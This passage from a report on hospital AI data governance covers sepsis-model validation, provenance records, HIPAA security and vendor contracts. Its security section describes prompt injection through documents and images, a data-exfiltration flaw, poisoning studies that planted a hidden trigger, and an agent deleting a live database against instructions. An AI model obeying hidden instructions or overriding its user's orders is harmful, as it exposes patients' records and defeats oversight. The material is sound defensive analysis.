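| Gaps | Breathing rate present in 90% of patient-hours on every ward | No admissions missing from any month |
| Labels against two doctors' reading | Kappa of at least 0.7, with a review of likely missed cases | Billing codes will do if coding habits have stayed stable |
| Coverage | At least 100 sepsis cases in each group the hospital makes a claim about | Every ward and age band |
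| Age of the data | Test set from the latest year | At least five winters |

The figure of 100 cases is based on how imprecise estimates from small samples are. If the model catches 60% of 20 cases in a group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. With 100 cases and the same detection rate, the range is about 50% to 70%, which is still wide but narrow enough to notice a serious failure.

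One named clinician should sign the result. For the sepsis model, this would be a senior intensive-care doctor or nurse who did not help build it. The reviewer would read 50 complete records before looking at any summary. Their main task is to judge whether the label means what ward staff will take it to mean. Software can count missing values, but it takes someone who has worked nights to know that a breathing rate of exactly 16 in every row is probably a guess. The reviewer can accept the data, accept them for a narrower use, such as adults on general wards, or reject them.

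Before launch, the model should run for a few months with its scores stored but hidden from staff, as Dutta's team did. This period produces the last labels that the alerts have not influenced. Once nurses see alerts, they will send more cultures for flagged patients, more of those patients will meet the definition of sepsis, and the model will seem to improve. Wong and colleagues warned of this effect in their study, though they were somewhat reassured to find that sepsis rates had not changed after launch.

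Each month after launch, staff should compare each ward's share of missing readings, number of alerts and rate of sepsis with its figures from the silent period. Twice a year, two doctors should read a sample of charts that includes patients who never triggered an alert. Staff should repeat the full test when there is a new laboratory analyser, a revised diagnosis code or a new ward, and when the scribe arrives. The clinician who signed the first result should have the power to suspend the model until it passes.

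## How is the origin of training data recorded?

When a clinician suspends the sepsis model because some lactate results look wrong, Northmere has to find out which patients, datasets and models the fault has reached. It can do that only if staff noted each step as they took it. Those notes make up the provenance record, which for hospital data has to answer eight questions:

- Source: which ward system, device or outside supplier produced the data?
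- Date: when did staff record them, and when did analysts copy them?
- Legal ground: which law allowed the copying, and for what purpose?
- Consent: had the patient agreed or objected by the day of the copy?
- Transformations: which scripts and people changed the data, and how?
- Licence: what terms bind anyone who uses them?
- Recipients: which people and organisations have a copy?
- Models: what has anyone trained on them?

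Records need to name the recipients of patient data rather than give only categories of recipient. In *Österreichische Post* (January 2023), the Court of Justice of the EU held that people can normally insist on knowing who received their data. HIPAA gives patients a narrower right to a list of certain disclosures from the previous six years. The list omits disclosures for treatment and the hospital's own operations, but includes those made to researchers under a waiver of patient authorization.

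### From one admission to a model

Suppose Anna Reyes spent six days in Northmere's Ohio hospital in March 2024. The analysts later copied her admission into SEP-4, the fourth version of their sepsis dataset, and used it to train SW-2, the second version of the warning model. Their record might look like this.

| Question | Admission 73316 | Dataset SEP-4 | Model SW-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ward record; emergency department's lactate analyser | 188,000 admissions from Northmere's own systems | The 169,200 admissions in SEP-4 from before 2025 |
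| Date | Care 3–9 March 2024; copy 12 January 2026 | Final on 2 February 2026 | Training 20 February 2026; live alerts from 1 June |
| Legal ground | Health care operations | Same, to reduce sepsis deaths on Northmere's wards | Same; a new purpose needs the AI committee's approval |
| Consent | No objection on 12 January 2026 | 12,000 admissions left out after objections | Later objections take effect at the next retraining |
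| Transformations | Script 3.1 changed lactate from 4.0 to 0.44 | Missing lactate left blank; rare inputs dropped | Training code and settings, by version |
| Licence | Northmere's own record | No use outside the hospital | No licence to anyone else |
| Recipients | Two named analysts | The same analysts and the bias auditor | Ward alert system |
| Models | All those trained on SEP-3 or SEP-4 | SW-2; bed forecast BF-1 | IC-1, an intensive-care forecast fine-tuned from SW-2 |

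The sites in Lyon and Leeds would enter their own legal grounds instead, including any section 251 support for the labelling in Leeds.

The table cannot list all 188,000 admissions, so each dataset version also needs a manifest, a file containing the coded number of every admission in that version. At 20 characters per number, the file is under 4 megabytes. The manifest is patient data, so Northmere should store it apart from the key that links codes to names.

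Reyes asks which models have used her data. The member of staff who holds the key answers in four steps:

1. They look up her code and find admission 73316.
2. They search the manifests and find the admission in SEP-3 and SEP-4.
3. They search the model register, which lists SW-1 (now retired) under SEP-3, and SW-2 and BF-1 under SEP-4.
4. They check whether anyone has built further models from those three, and find IC-1.

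The answer is four models. IC-1 is the easiest to miss because the analysts fine-tuned it on other patients' data, and her admission data influenced it only through SW-2's weights.

In mid-July 2026 a nurse notices that emergency patients who are plainly very ill have normal lactate scores. Reyes's lactate was 4.0 mmol/L, above the warning level of about 2, but script 3.1 divided it by nine. The script does this to convert mg/dL to mmol/L, which the analyser has reported directly since an update in October 2023. As a result, the script has been making dangerously high readings look normal.

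A search of SEP-4 finds 6,300 admissions with an emergency lactate result that came after the update and passed through script 3.1. Of these, 3,500 were used to train SW-2 and 2,800 to test it, so the test data contained the same mistake and could not expose it. If the live system uses the same script, the search must also cover patients whom SW-2 has scored since 1 June. There are about 370, and clinicians should review their charts first because a false low score may have delayed their treatment. Without the record, Northmere would have to recheck all 188,000 admissions and would still not know which live scores to distrust.

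### What the common tools leave out

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on those that accompany electronic components. A datasheet states why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and who maintains it. It is written for people who don't know the data and are deciding whether to use it, so it describes the collection as a whole and cannot show whether a particular patient is in it.

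In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues at Google introduced model cards, which describe a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The template requires little information about training data when the developer cannot share the details. A vendor can therefore publish a card that looks complete but hardly describes the patients whose data trained the model.

Lineage software that follows the OpenLineage standard automatically logs each run of a script and the tables it read and wrote. This would have linked script 3.1 to SEP-4. The software usually tracks tables and columns rather than patients, though, and the log has a gap when an analyst corrects a spreadsheet by hand and loads it back.

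FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is the main standard for exchanging health records, and its Provenance format can attach a history to a single result. For Reyes's lactate, it would identify the stored value, the script that produced it, the time, and the analyser's original reading. But most fields are optional, and the core US data set for record exchange includes only the author's organisation and a time stamp as provenance. Analysts also tend to lose this history when they flatten FHIR records into a table for training.

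| Question | Datasheet | Model card | Lineage software | FHIR Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Date | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Legal ground | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Consent of each patient | No | No | No | By a link to a consent record |
| Transformations | In words | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | Yes | For the model | No | No |
| Recipients | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
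| Models | If someone updates it | Only the model itself | If the training job is connected | No |

Northmere's own register therefore has to join them. The main expense is staff time, because someone has to enter the legal ground and recipients by hand.

### How often documentation is missing or wrong

Two audits in 2025 examined the public summaries of AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reviewed. Lin and colleagues found that study design was missing from 46.7% of the summaries for 691 devices, training sample size from 53.3%, and demographic information from 95.5%. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* reported an average score of 3.3 on a 17-point scale for 1,012 summaries. Companies may have given the FDA more information than they published, so the audits don't measure what developers know,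 but a hospital choosing between two products has only the published information.

People copy public datasets, alter them and repost them under new names. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) traced medical image collections to sharing sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face, and found copies with vague licences, missing details and no permanent identifier. Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly not medical, and found that hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them and gave the wrong one for over half of the others checked.

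In medicine, losing track of where data came from can produce false results. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2025) checked DermaMNIST, a popular set of small skin images derived from an older collection, HAM10000. The original has 10,015 photographs of only 7,470 skin lesions, so many lesions appear more than once. DermaMNIST splits the photographs without grouping them by lesion, which puts pictures of the same lesion in both the training and the test data. A model can then score well by recognising lesions from its training data. The audit also found duplicates and wrong labels in Fitzpatrick17k, another widely used skin collection.

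Roberts and colleagues (2021) found similar faults in 62 studies that used chest scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some teams had trained their models on "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from other collections and renamed, so they may have unknowingly tested the models on images used in training. Others compared scans of adults with COVID-19 to pneumonia scans of children aged one to five, so their models may have learned to tell adults from children.

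Sometimes nobody can trace the patients in a dataset. A stroke dataset of 5,110 rows on Kaggle lists its source as confidential and asks people to use it only for education, yet researchers have published many prediction models trained on it. Outsiders can inspect public collections like this one, but nobody has audited private hospital datasets on the same scale, and their records of origin may be better or worse.

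Reports for HHS in July 2026 discussed the idea of a public repository of AI training datasets. A repository would make copied datasets easier to trace if it gave every dataset a permanent identifier and rejected any version that did not list the dataset it was derived from. It would be less useful to a hospital buying a sepsis tool, because vendors train such tools largely on private records.

### The American label and its removal

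From January 2025, a US rule covered part of this gap by requiring certified health record software to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool supplied with it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, published the rule, known as HTI-1, in January 2024. ONC's certification programme is voluntary, but nearly all general hospitals use certified products, which Medicare's data-exchange programmes require.

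Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the attributes on the label, including who built and paid for the tool, the patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, its validation, and the plan for monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, the duty applied to any tool the software company supplied, even if another firm had built it. But a developer could mark some fields, including those on external validation, as having no information available.

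ONC proposed abolishing the duty in December 2025, and its final rule, HTI-5, does so. The rule was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by its audit office, GAO. It removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists three requirements removed from the criterion on decision support: displaying source attributes, managing risk, and keeping both up to date.

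ONC's proposal gave four reasons, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, quotes and disputes in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). First, ONC argued that most clinicians "lack the time or technical background" to use the attributes, and said it knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened one. Second, it had seen no proof of the savings and better decisions promised in HTI-1. Third, developers of certified software complained that rivals selling similar AI outside the programme had no such duty. Fourth, ONC expected lighter rules to encourage innovation. In the final rule, it added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, as Nonalgorithmic reports.

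Bonta's office had been asking California hospitals about their algorithms since August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased and could not see how the vendor had built it. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta also cited a March 2025 CHAI survey in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency in AI as important. He argued that ONC should improve the labels if they were hard to use.

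A large majority of the public comments also opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some pointed out that the label's main readers were a hospital's purchasing, safety and governance staff. That point seems the best answer to ONC's first reason, because an AI committee needs a description of the training data once, before the tool goes live, even if a nurse on shift has no use for it. The lack of evidence is unsurprising, because the duty had applied for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it. The complaint about uneven rules is fairer, though extending the duty to the rivals would also have answered it.

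ONC had also planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that favours the rule, reports that small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get privacy and security features into a contract. These providers will also find it hardest to get contracts that include the facts about an AI model.

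The estimated saving of $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year, is for the whole rule, and ONC's case for dropping the labels relies on only part of that saving. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make record software, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention the labels.

The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is a weak replacement. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use inputs measuring race, sex, age or disability. The cost-based software that Obermeyer's team studied did not use race as an input, so such a search would have missed it. In 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* presented the HTI-1 information as a way to help meet this rule. Hospitals must still comply, but they lose that guaranteed source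 of information. Many decision tools inside record software also never go through FDA review.

### What a hospital must now collect for itself

Northmere's Ohio site should export the 31 attributes for every predictive tool it runs before 28 December, while vendors still have to show them. The site can then use the copies as a baseline if a vendor later changes a model without saying what changed.

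After that date, disclosure depends largely on developers' goodwill. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic has promised to keep providing the documents voluntarily. Smaller developers have no obligation to do the same. CHAI publishes its own model card, which it tried out in 36 health systems in 2025, and hospitals can ask vendors to fill it in. The discussion of vendors explains how a contract can require them to answer.

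Northmere's local validation and monthly ward checks can replace the vendor's performance figures and monitoring, but no local test can show whose records trained the model, who funded it, or whether the developer had the right to use those records. If a vendor refuses to answer these questions, the register should list the fields as refused, and a named member of the AI committee should sign before the tool goes live.

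## How is patient data kept secure when staff and AI systems use it?

Northmere's register lists everyone who is meant to have its patients' data, and security means keeping the data from everyone else. Theft is the best-documented threat, followed by staff pasting records into unapproved tools. There is less evidence so far of harm from AI systems with too much access, from hidden instructions in documents that an AI reads, or from tampering with training data.

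### Theft and ransomware

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. They often copy the records first and threaten to publish them. A ransomware attack in February 2024 on Change Healthcare, which processes US insurance claims, caused the largest health data breach on record. It affected 192.7 million people, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026). The attackers used a stolen password on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check such as a code sent to a phone. In 2025 the UK regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million after attackers got in where multi-factor authentication was also missing.

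HHS publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 or more people. The HIPAA Journal (2026) counted almost 34 million people affected in the first half of 2026, 22.1% fewer than a year earlier. The full-year total for 2025 is less certain. Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* gives at least 61.6 million people, from an early count by The HIPAA Journal, while Compliancy Group's *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics in 2026* gives about 138.5 million records. Late reports may explain part of the gap. The improvement in 2026 may not last, since Paubox's *HIPAA Breach Report for August 2026* (2026) lists a July breach at the dental insurer DentaQuest that affected 15 million people.

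Attackers often reach hospital data through a contractor. TriZetto Provider Solutions, a billing company, reported a breach affecting 3.4 million people in February, according to TechTarget (2026). NYC Health + Hospitals' *Notice of Data Breach* describes an intruder who copied files from the New York hospital system and seems to have entered through a vendor. The intruder had access from about 25 November 2025 to 11 February 2026. The hospitals took about ten weeks to notice the intrusion and about nine more days to end it.

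An AI project adds to this risk mainly by creating more copies of patient data. Northmere's research store, the scribe's recordings and the logs of both systems are all worth stealing, so the hospital has to protect each of them as carefully as the main record.

### Records in unapproved tools

Many clinicians use AI tools that their employer has not approved, but nobody has measured this well. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, cites a survey reported by The HIPAA Journal in which 40% of hospital staff had seen colleagues use unapproved AI and 20% admitted using it themselves. These figures closely match those from a survey of more than 500 hospital staff that Wolters Kluwer Health, a medical publisher, ran in December 2025.

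The security company Netskope tracks what staff do rather than relying on what they report. In its 2025 Threat Labs Healthcare report, 71% of health workers still used personal AI accounts, down from 87% a year earlier, according to NetSec.News' *Use of PHI for GenAI and Cloud Accounts Violates Patient Privacy*. Regulated health data accounted for 81% of the data policy violations Netskope recorded, according to The HIPAA Journal. Netskope sells software that blocks uploads of such data, and its customers may not be typical hospitals.

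Surveys of AI use in general give higher figures, but they include approved tools. The American Medical Association found that 81% of physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Ashoo notes that this total includes 9% who were not sure which uses their practice had adopted. According to the industry blog HIStalk, another Wolters Kluwer survey found that 46% of nurses used generative AI at work, and most said that their organisation had no formal AI policy or training. Without a policy, it is hard for staff to know which tools are unapproved.

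These uploads barely show in the national breach totals. Many involve fewer than 500 patients, so they are left off HHS's public list, and HHS has no category for AI. One upload large enough for the list happened at Johns Hopkins, which had to alert 3,182 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI tool* (2026). That is about one ten-thousandth of the number of people affected by all large breaches in the first half of the year.

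### Two incidents in autumn 2026

Weill Cornell Medicine, a medical school and research centre in New York, announced on 5 November that people there had put imaging patients' information into AI tools for research, which its privacy policies forbade without the patients' permission. According to Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, they entered medical record numbers, scan identification numbers, dates and times, the names of facilities and clinicians, and clinical details such as diagnoses and treatment plans. They did not enter patients' names, contact details, Social Security numbers or financial information.

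Leaving out names was not enough, though the researchers may have thought it was. Record numbers and exact dates are both on the Safe Harbor list, and anyone with access to the hospital's systems could use a record number to find the patient.

The uploads took place between 10 and 20 June, in breach of a written rule, and Weill Cornell discovered them eleven weeks later, on 6 September. It notified the public on the sixtieth day after the discovery, the last day HIPAA allows for telling patients. Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. It found no sign of misuse or unauthorised access. Training may help people who did not know the rule, but it would not help Weill Cornell detect future uploads sooner.

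Monument Health, which runs hospitals in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked the AI tool OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. OpenEvidence answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. According to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), the physician was using it to support decisions about care, and Monument was concerned about how the tool handled sensitive patient information.

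Before staff at MaineHealth, a hospital group in Maine, open OpenEvidence, they see a warning titled *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*. MaineHealth has no business associate agreement with OpenEvidence because the two failed to agree on terms. OpenEvidence offers clinicians their own agreement to accept, but MaineHealth tells staff that this does not cover the hospital's data. A doctor who accepts it may still believe that the tool is safe for patient records.

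Monument relied on clinicians to keep patient details out of OpenEvidence, a tool that anyone with a medical licence could open, and that safeguard failed. The block ended that use on the hospital's systems, but Patrick Woodard, the chief information officer, then faced objections from people who wanted the tool. A study in JAMA counted 271 million questions to OpenEvidence from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, though it did not establish whether the answers were accurate or improved care.

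A block also doesn't stop staff from using the tool on personal phones. It probably works best as a stopgap while the hospital finds an approved tool that answers the same questions. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reported on 4 December that the company was offering hospitals free systemwide deployment inside their record systems. This could bring the tool under a hospital's own contract, but would also bring it much closer to the full patient record.

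Ethics review does not prevent accidental uploads of patient data to outside AI tools. Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, reported that someone had accidentally uploaded a file with record numbers and dates of birth to an outside AI platform during a study that its review board had approved. Such boards usually examine a study's purpose and its plan for the data, and it is not their role to monitor researchers' computer use.

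### AI agents with too much access

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes steps on its own, such as opening records, booking appointments or sending messages. Suppose Northmere adds one that reads referral letters, looks up each patient and proposes an appointment. The quickest way to set it up would be to let it log in as a doctor, but it could then open every record that the doctor can, and the audit log would record its activity as hers.

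There are few published cases of agents misusing access in hospitals, so the best-known failure comes from the software industry. In July 2025, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit responded by separating live databases from test ones. That was the right kind of repair, because an agent cannot delete data its account has no permission to access, even if it misreads an instruction.

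Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material an AI system reads, makes it more dangerous to give these systems broad access to patient data. A language model receives its instructions and documents as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Staff may not notice the hidden text, which can be tiny or match the colour of the page. Clusmann and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in medical images and found that all four commercial models they tested could be made to give harmful answers, such as overlooking a tumour. Newer models have replaced those four, but in December 2025 OpenAI still described the problem as unlikely ever to be fully solved.

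Earlier in 2025, Microsoft repaired a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker extract a company's internal data by sending a single email. Microsoft knew of no customers harmed. The case matters to hospitals because they receive documents from strangers all day.

The model cannot reliably ignore hidden instructions, so the hospital has to limit what the agent could do if it followed one. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 against combining three things in one agent: private data, text from outsiders, and a way to send information out. Northmere's referral agent must read letters from outsiders and look up patients, so the hospital should remove its ability to send information out. The agent can propose an appointment inside the booking system, but a clerk approves it, and the agent's account cannot send email or open web pages.

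### Corrupted training data

An attacker could also tamper with the text or records that a model learns from, which is called data poisoning. The most cited medical evidence is a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues at New York University. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a public collection of text from the internet and other sources, with AI-written medical misinformation, then trained language models on the result.

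In one experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the clean text. The 2,000 or so articles containing the false claims cost about $5 to generate. The damaged models did as well as the clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a hospital relying on those scores would not have detected the problem. The researchers also compared a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

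Later work suggests that the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training text. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in October 2025 that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. If this holds for larger models, a bigger training set offers little protection. However, the planted behaviour was crude. The model produced gibberish when it met a particular phrase, and subtle medical errors may be harder to plant. Both studies were also experiments, not attacks found in a working hospital tool.

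Northmere cannot inspect the text used to train the scribe's language model, but it can ask how the vendor screens that text and check a sample of the scribe's drug names and doses against the hospital's formulary. For the sepsis model, an accident is more likely than an attack, as when script 3.1 corrupted thousands of lactate readings. The same controls protect against both accidents and attacks. Only two named people can change the research store, software records a digital fingerprint of each dataset version so that later changes can be detected, and someone outside the model team keeps the test records.

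### What the HIPAA Security Rule requires

The Security Rule covers electronic protected health information. It applies to Northmere's Ohio site and its business associates, and it does not mention AI. A hospital must accurately and thoroughly analyze the risks to its data, then reduce them to a reasonable level. It must limit access to authorized people and programs, give each user a unique identity, and log activity in its systems. It must also train staff, back up its data and plan for emergencies.

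Some of the rule's specifications are "required" and others, including encryption, are "addressable". The hospital must assess whether encryption is reasonable in its circumstances and use it if so. If not, it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. Many people mistakenly take "addressable" to mean optional. Northmere could perhaps justify an old bedside monitor that cannot encrypt its readings, if the monitor sits on a closed network, but it could hardly justify an unencrypted laptop holding the sepsis dataset.

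HHS published a proposal on 6 January 2025 that would remove this distinction and make much of the rule more specific. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) lists the main duties.

| Subject | Current rule | January 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Thorough, with no fixed interval | Review at least once a year |
| Inventory | No explicit duty | List of technology assets and a map of the network |
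| Logging in | Unique identity for each user | Multi-factor authentication as well |
| Encryption | Addressable | Mandatory, with limited exceptions |
| Testing | Periodic evaluation | Weakness scans every six months, simulated attacks every year |
| Contractors | Written contract | Yearly written proof of technical safeguards as well |
| Compliance audit | No fixed duty | At least once a year |

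In its commentary on the proposal, HHS says the inventory and risk analysis should cover AI software that creates, receives, stores or sends electronic patient information. HHS also treats patient information in training data, and in the models built from it, as subject to the Security Rule. Northmere would have to list the sepsis model, the scribe and the referral agent, along with the data each can access. The inventory would still leave out any chatbot that staff paste records into without the hospital's knowledge.

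The proposal is not law, although some compliance websites describe it as final. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, HHS has since moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long-term actions". The firm expects HHS to adopt only the less controversial parts. HHS could still miss the new date or drop the rule.

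Hospitals object mostly to the cost and pace of the proposed HIPAA security rule overhaul, which drew nearly 5,000 comments to HHS. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospital technology chiefs, joined more than 100 health systems and other providers in asking HHS to withdraw the proposal, citing its financial burden and unreasonable timelines. HHS estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion. The EHR Association objects that the draft would require encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming any source. It wants HHS to cite its own existing cybersecurity guidelines, though HHS last updated the main ones in 2023.

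The complaint about vague standards is easy to address. Cost is a more serious objection for a small rural hospital, which might have to replace old equipment that cannot encrypt data. It is a weaker argument against multi-factor authentication, given the breach that occurred at Change Healthcare without it. Northmere should adopt multi-factor authentication now, along with the inventory, which it needs anyway to run its register.

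The sites in Lyon and Leeds follow Article 32 of the GDPR and its UK equivalent. Both require security appropriate to the risk and give encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing as examples. Neither sets a schedule like the one HHS has proposed.

### Controls for Northmere

The first control is a short list of approved tools that covers the tasks for which staff might otherwise use unapproved ones. The University of Rochester Medical Center's *HIPAA Highlights* (2026) names Qualified Health as the AI tool for staff to use with any patient information. A single name is easier to remember than a list of banned products. Approval must also cover the exact version. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), guidance from a law firm, advises providers to confirm that a business associate agreement exists for the specific product tier they use. The agreement may cover the business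 version of a chatbot but not the free one.

USA Health, a hospital system in Alabama, also blocks uploads that look like patient information from its own machines to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Northmere could do the same, but a filter that looks for names and Social Security numbers might have missed the Weill Cornell files, so Northmere's should recognise its own record and scan numbers. The filter should also alert the privacy officer, who could then call the person the same day instead of finding out eleven weeks later. A first offence that someone reports voluntarily should lead to help rather than punishment, or staff will use these tools on their phones instead.

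Every AI system then gets its own account, with only the access its task needs.

| System | Can read | Can write | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model | Vital signs and blood results of current inpatients | A score | Read letters or past admissions |
| Ambient scribe | The current consultation and that patient's medication list | A draft note | Sign a note or open another patient's record |
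| Referral agent | New referral letters and the matching patient's appointments | A proposed booking | Send email or open web pages |

The referral agent might handle 150 patients a day. If it used a doctor's login, one hidden instruction could expose records from all 200,000 admissions, but with its own account it could reach only the appointments of the patients in that day's letters. Northmere can also limit how many records an account opens per hour. For an account that normally opens 20, it could block access at 60 and alert the security officer.

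The logs should name both the agent and the person it is working for. An entry might read "referral agent, for clerk J. Moss, opened appointments of patient 73316, after letter 5520". If a letter turns out to contain a hidden instruction, staff can search for everything the agent did after reading it. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Protections Policy* separates the people who build an AI system from those who connect it to data and those who use it. Northmere could use the same division to decide who may widen an agent's access. The person who builds the agent should not be able to widen its access alone.

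Prompts need an expiry date because they often contain the full text of letters. Northmere might delete the text of prompts and answers from its approved chatbot after 30 days. For six years, it might keep a log showing only who used the chatbot, when and for which patient. HIPAA requires hospitals to keep their security documentation for the same period. Scribe audio can be deleted once the doctor has signed the note and staff have finished their quality check, unless a patient disputes the note or asks for the recording first.

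A court can also stop a vendor from deleting data on schedule. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. The order did not cover customers whose agreements kept OpenAI from storing their chats. A service that stores no chats is therefore safer for the most sensitive clinics, such as psychiatry, than one that promises to delete them.

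### When patient data have already entered a model

Suppose a Northmere doctor pastes 40 discharge letters into a personal chatbot account, and the account's settings allow the company to train on conversations. The policy should tell staff what to do in this order:

1. Export the conversation history before deleting anything, since it is the only complete list of the patients involved. Staff at two mental health facilities in Washington State who had used ChatGPT had to delete what they had uploaded and then their accounts, according to Yam News. Without an export first, a hospital may never know exactly what left.
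2. Find out whether the company trained on the letters or only answered the prompts, since deleting them does not change a model already trained on them.
3. Ask the company in writing to delete the letters from its logs, backups and future training sets, to stop staff there from reviewing them, and to confirm when it has finished.
4. If training has taken place, ask which models it affected and whether the company will retrain them or test them for leakage. The unlearning methods described earlier are not reliable enough to close the case. For one of Northmere's own models, the committee can simply withdraw it and retrain without the letters.
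5. Decide whether the law requires notice, and send it.

Under HIPAA, Northmere must presume that an improper disclosure is a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information has been compromised. It must consider at least four factors: how sensitive and identifiable the data are, who received them, whether anyone obtained or viewed them, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The hospital will usually fail this test if a company with no contract holds letters that include names, even if the company promises to delete them. If it fails, it must tell patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, it must also tell HHS in the same period.

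Hospitals in Lyon and Leeds have less time. Unless a risk to patients is unlikely, they must report the breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and they must tell the patients without undue delay if the risk is high. A hospital can't find out in three days whether a company has trained on a letter, so it should state in its first report that this is still unknown and give a date for the next one. It should write to patients just as plainly, telling anyone whose record may have been used in training that it has asked the company to delete the record, but that this may not remove its information from the model.

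## What may AI vendors do with the patient data they receive?

A vendor that handles patient data for a hospital may use it only as their contract and privacy law allow. For Northmere's scribe, the contract is a business associate agreement in Ohio and, in Lyon and Leeds, a processor contract under Article 28 of the GDPR or its UK equivalent. Vendors often supply a standard contract, and one sentence in it about de-identified data can let them train their models on every consultation they record. Neither type of contract covers what patients type into a chatbot or send to an app of their own choice.

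### The contract, clause by clause

| Clause | Business associate agreement (HIPAA) | Processor contract (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Those the contract lists, and nothing the hospital itself could not lawfully do, with narrow exceptions | Only what the hospital instructs in writing |
| Subcontractors | Must accept the same restrictions | Must accept the same duties, and need the hospital's written permission |
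| Deletion | Return or destroy at the end, if feasible | Delete or return at the end, as the hospital chooses |
| Breach notice | Without unreasonable delay, within 60 days of discovery | Without undue delay |
| Audit | HHS may inspect | The hospital, or an auditor it appoints, may inspect |

If the contract lets the scribe company use recordings "to provide the service", the company can transcribe them, draft notes and fix faults. Many vendors add "and improve", which could cover training their models. Even without those words, a US vendor might argue that improving its software counts as "proper management and administration", one of HIPAA's exceptions. That phrase fits payroll and legal advice more naturally than product development, but HHS has given little guidance on its limits. Northmere should therefore settle the point in the contract.

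The scribe company may rent servers from one firm and send transcripts to another firm's language model. HIPAA requires the scribe company to sign an agreement with each firm, but Northmere does not have to approve the firms or even know their names. Under the GDPR, a hospital can give a vendor general permission in advance to use subcontractors, but the vendor must then tell the hospital about each change of subcontractor in time for it to object.

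Neither law sets a specific number of days for keeping recordings during the contract. When the contract ends, a US vendor that cannot feasibly return or destroy the information must keep protecting it and may use it only for the purposes that prevent its return or destruction. This rule would be hard to apply to a model trained on identifiable letters, because the vendor cannot remove the letters from the weights and could hardly sell the model to other hospitals under that restriction. Nobody seems to have tested this in court.

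The time limits for reporting breaches can also add up. HIPAA gives the vendor up to 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital up to 60 more to tell patients, so a patient could wait 120 days to find out. If the vendor legally counts as the hospital's agent, both periods start when the vendor discovers the breach. In Europe, the hospital's 72 hours normally start when the vendor reports the breach, so a slow vendor also delays the hospital's deadline.

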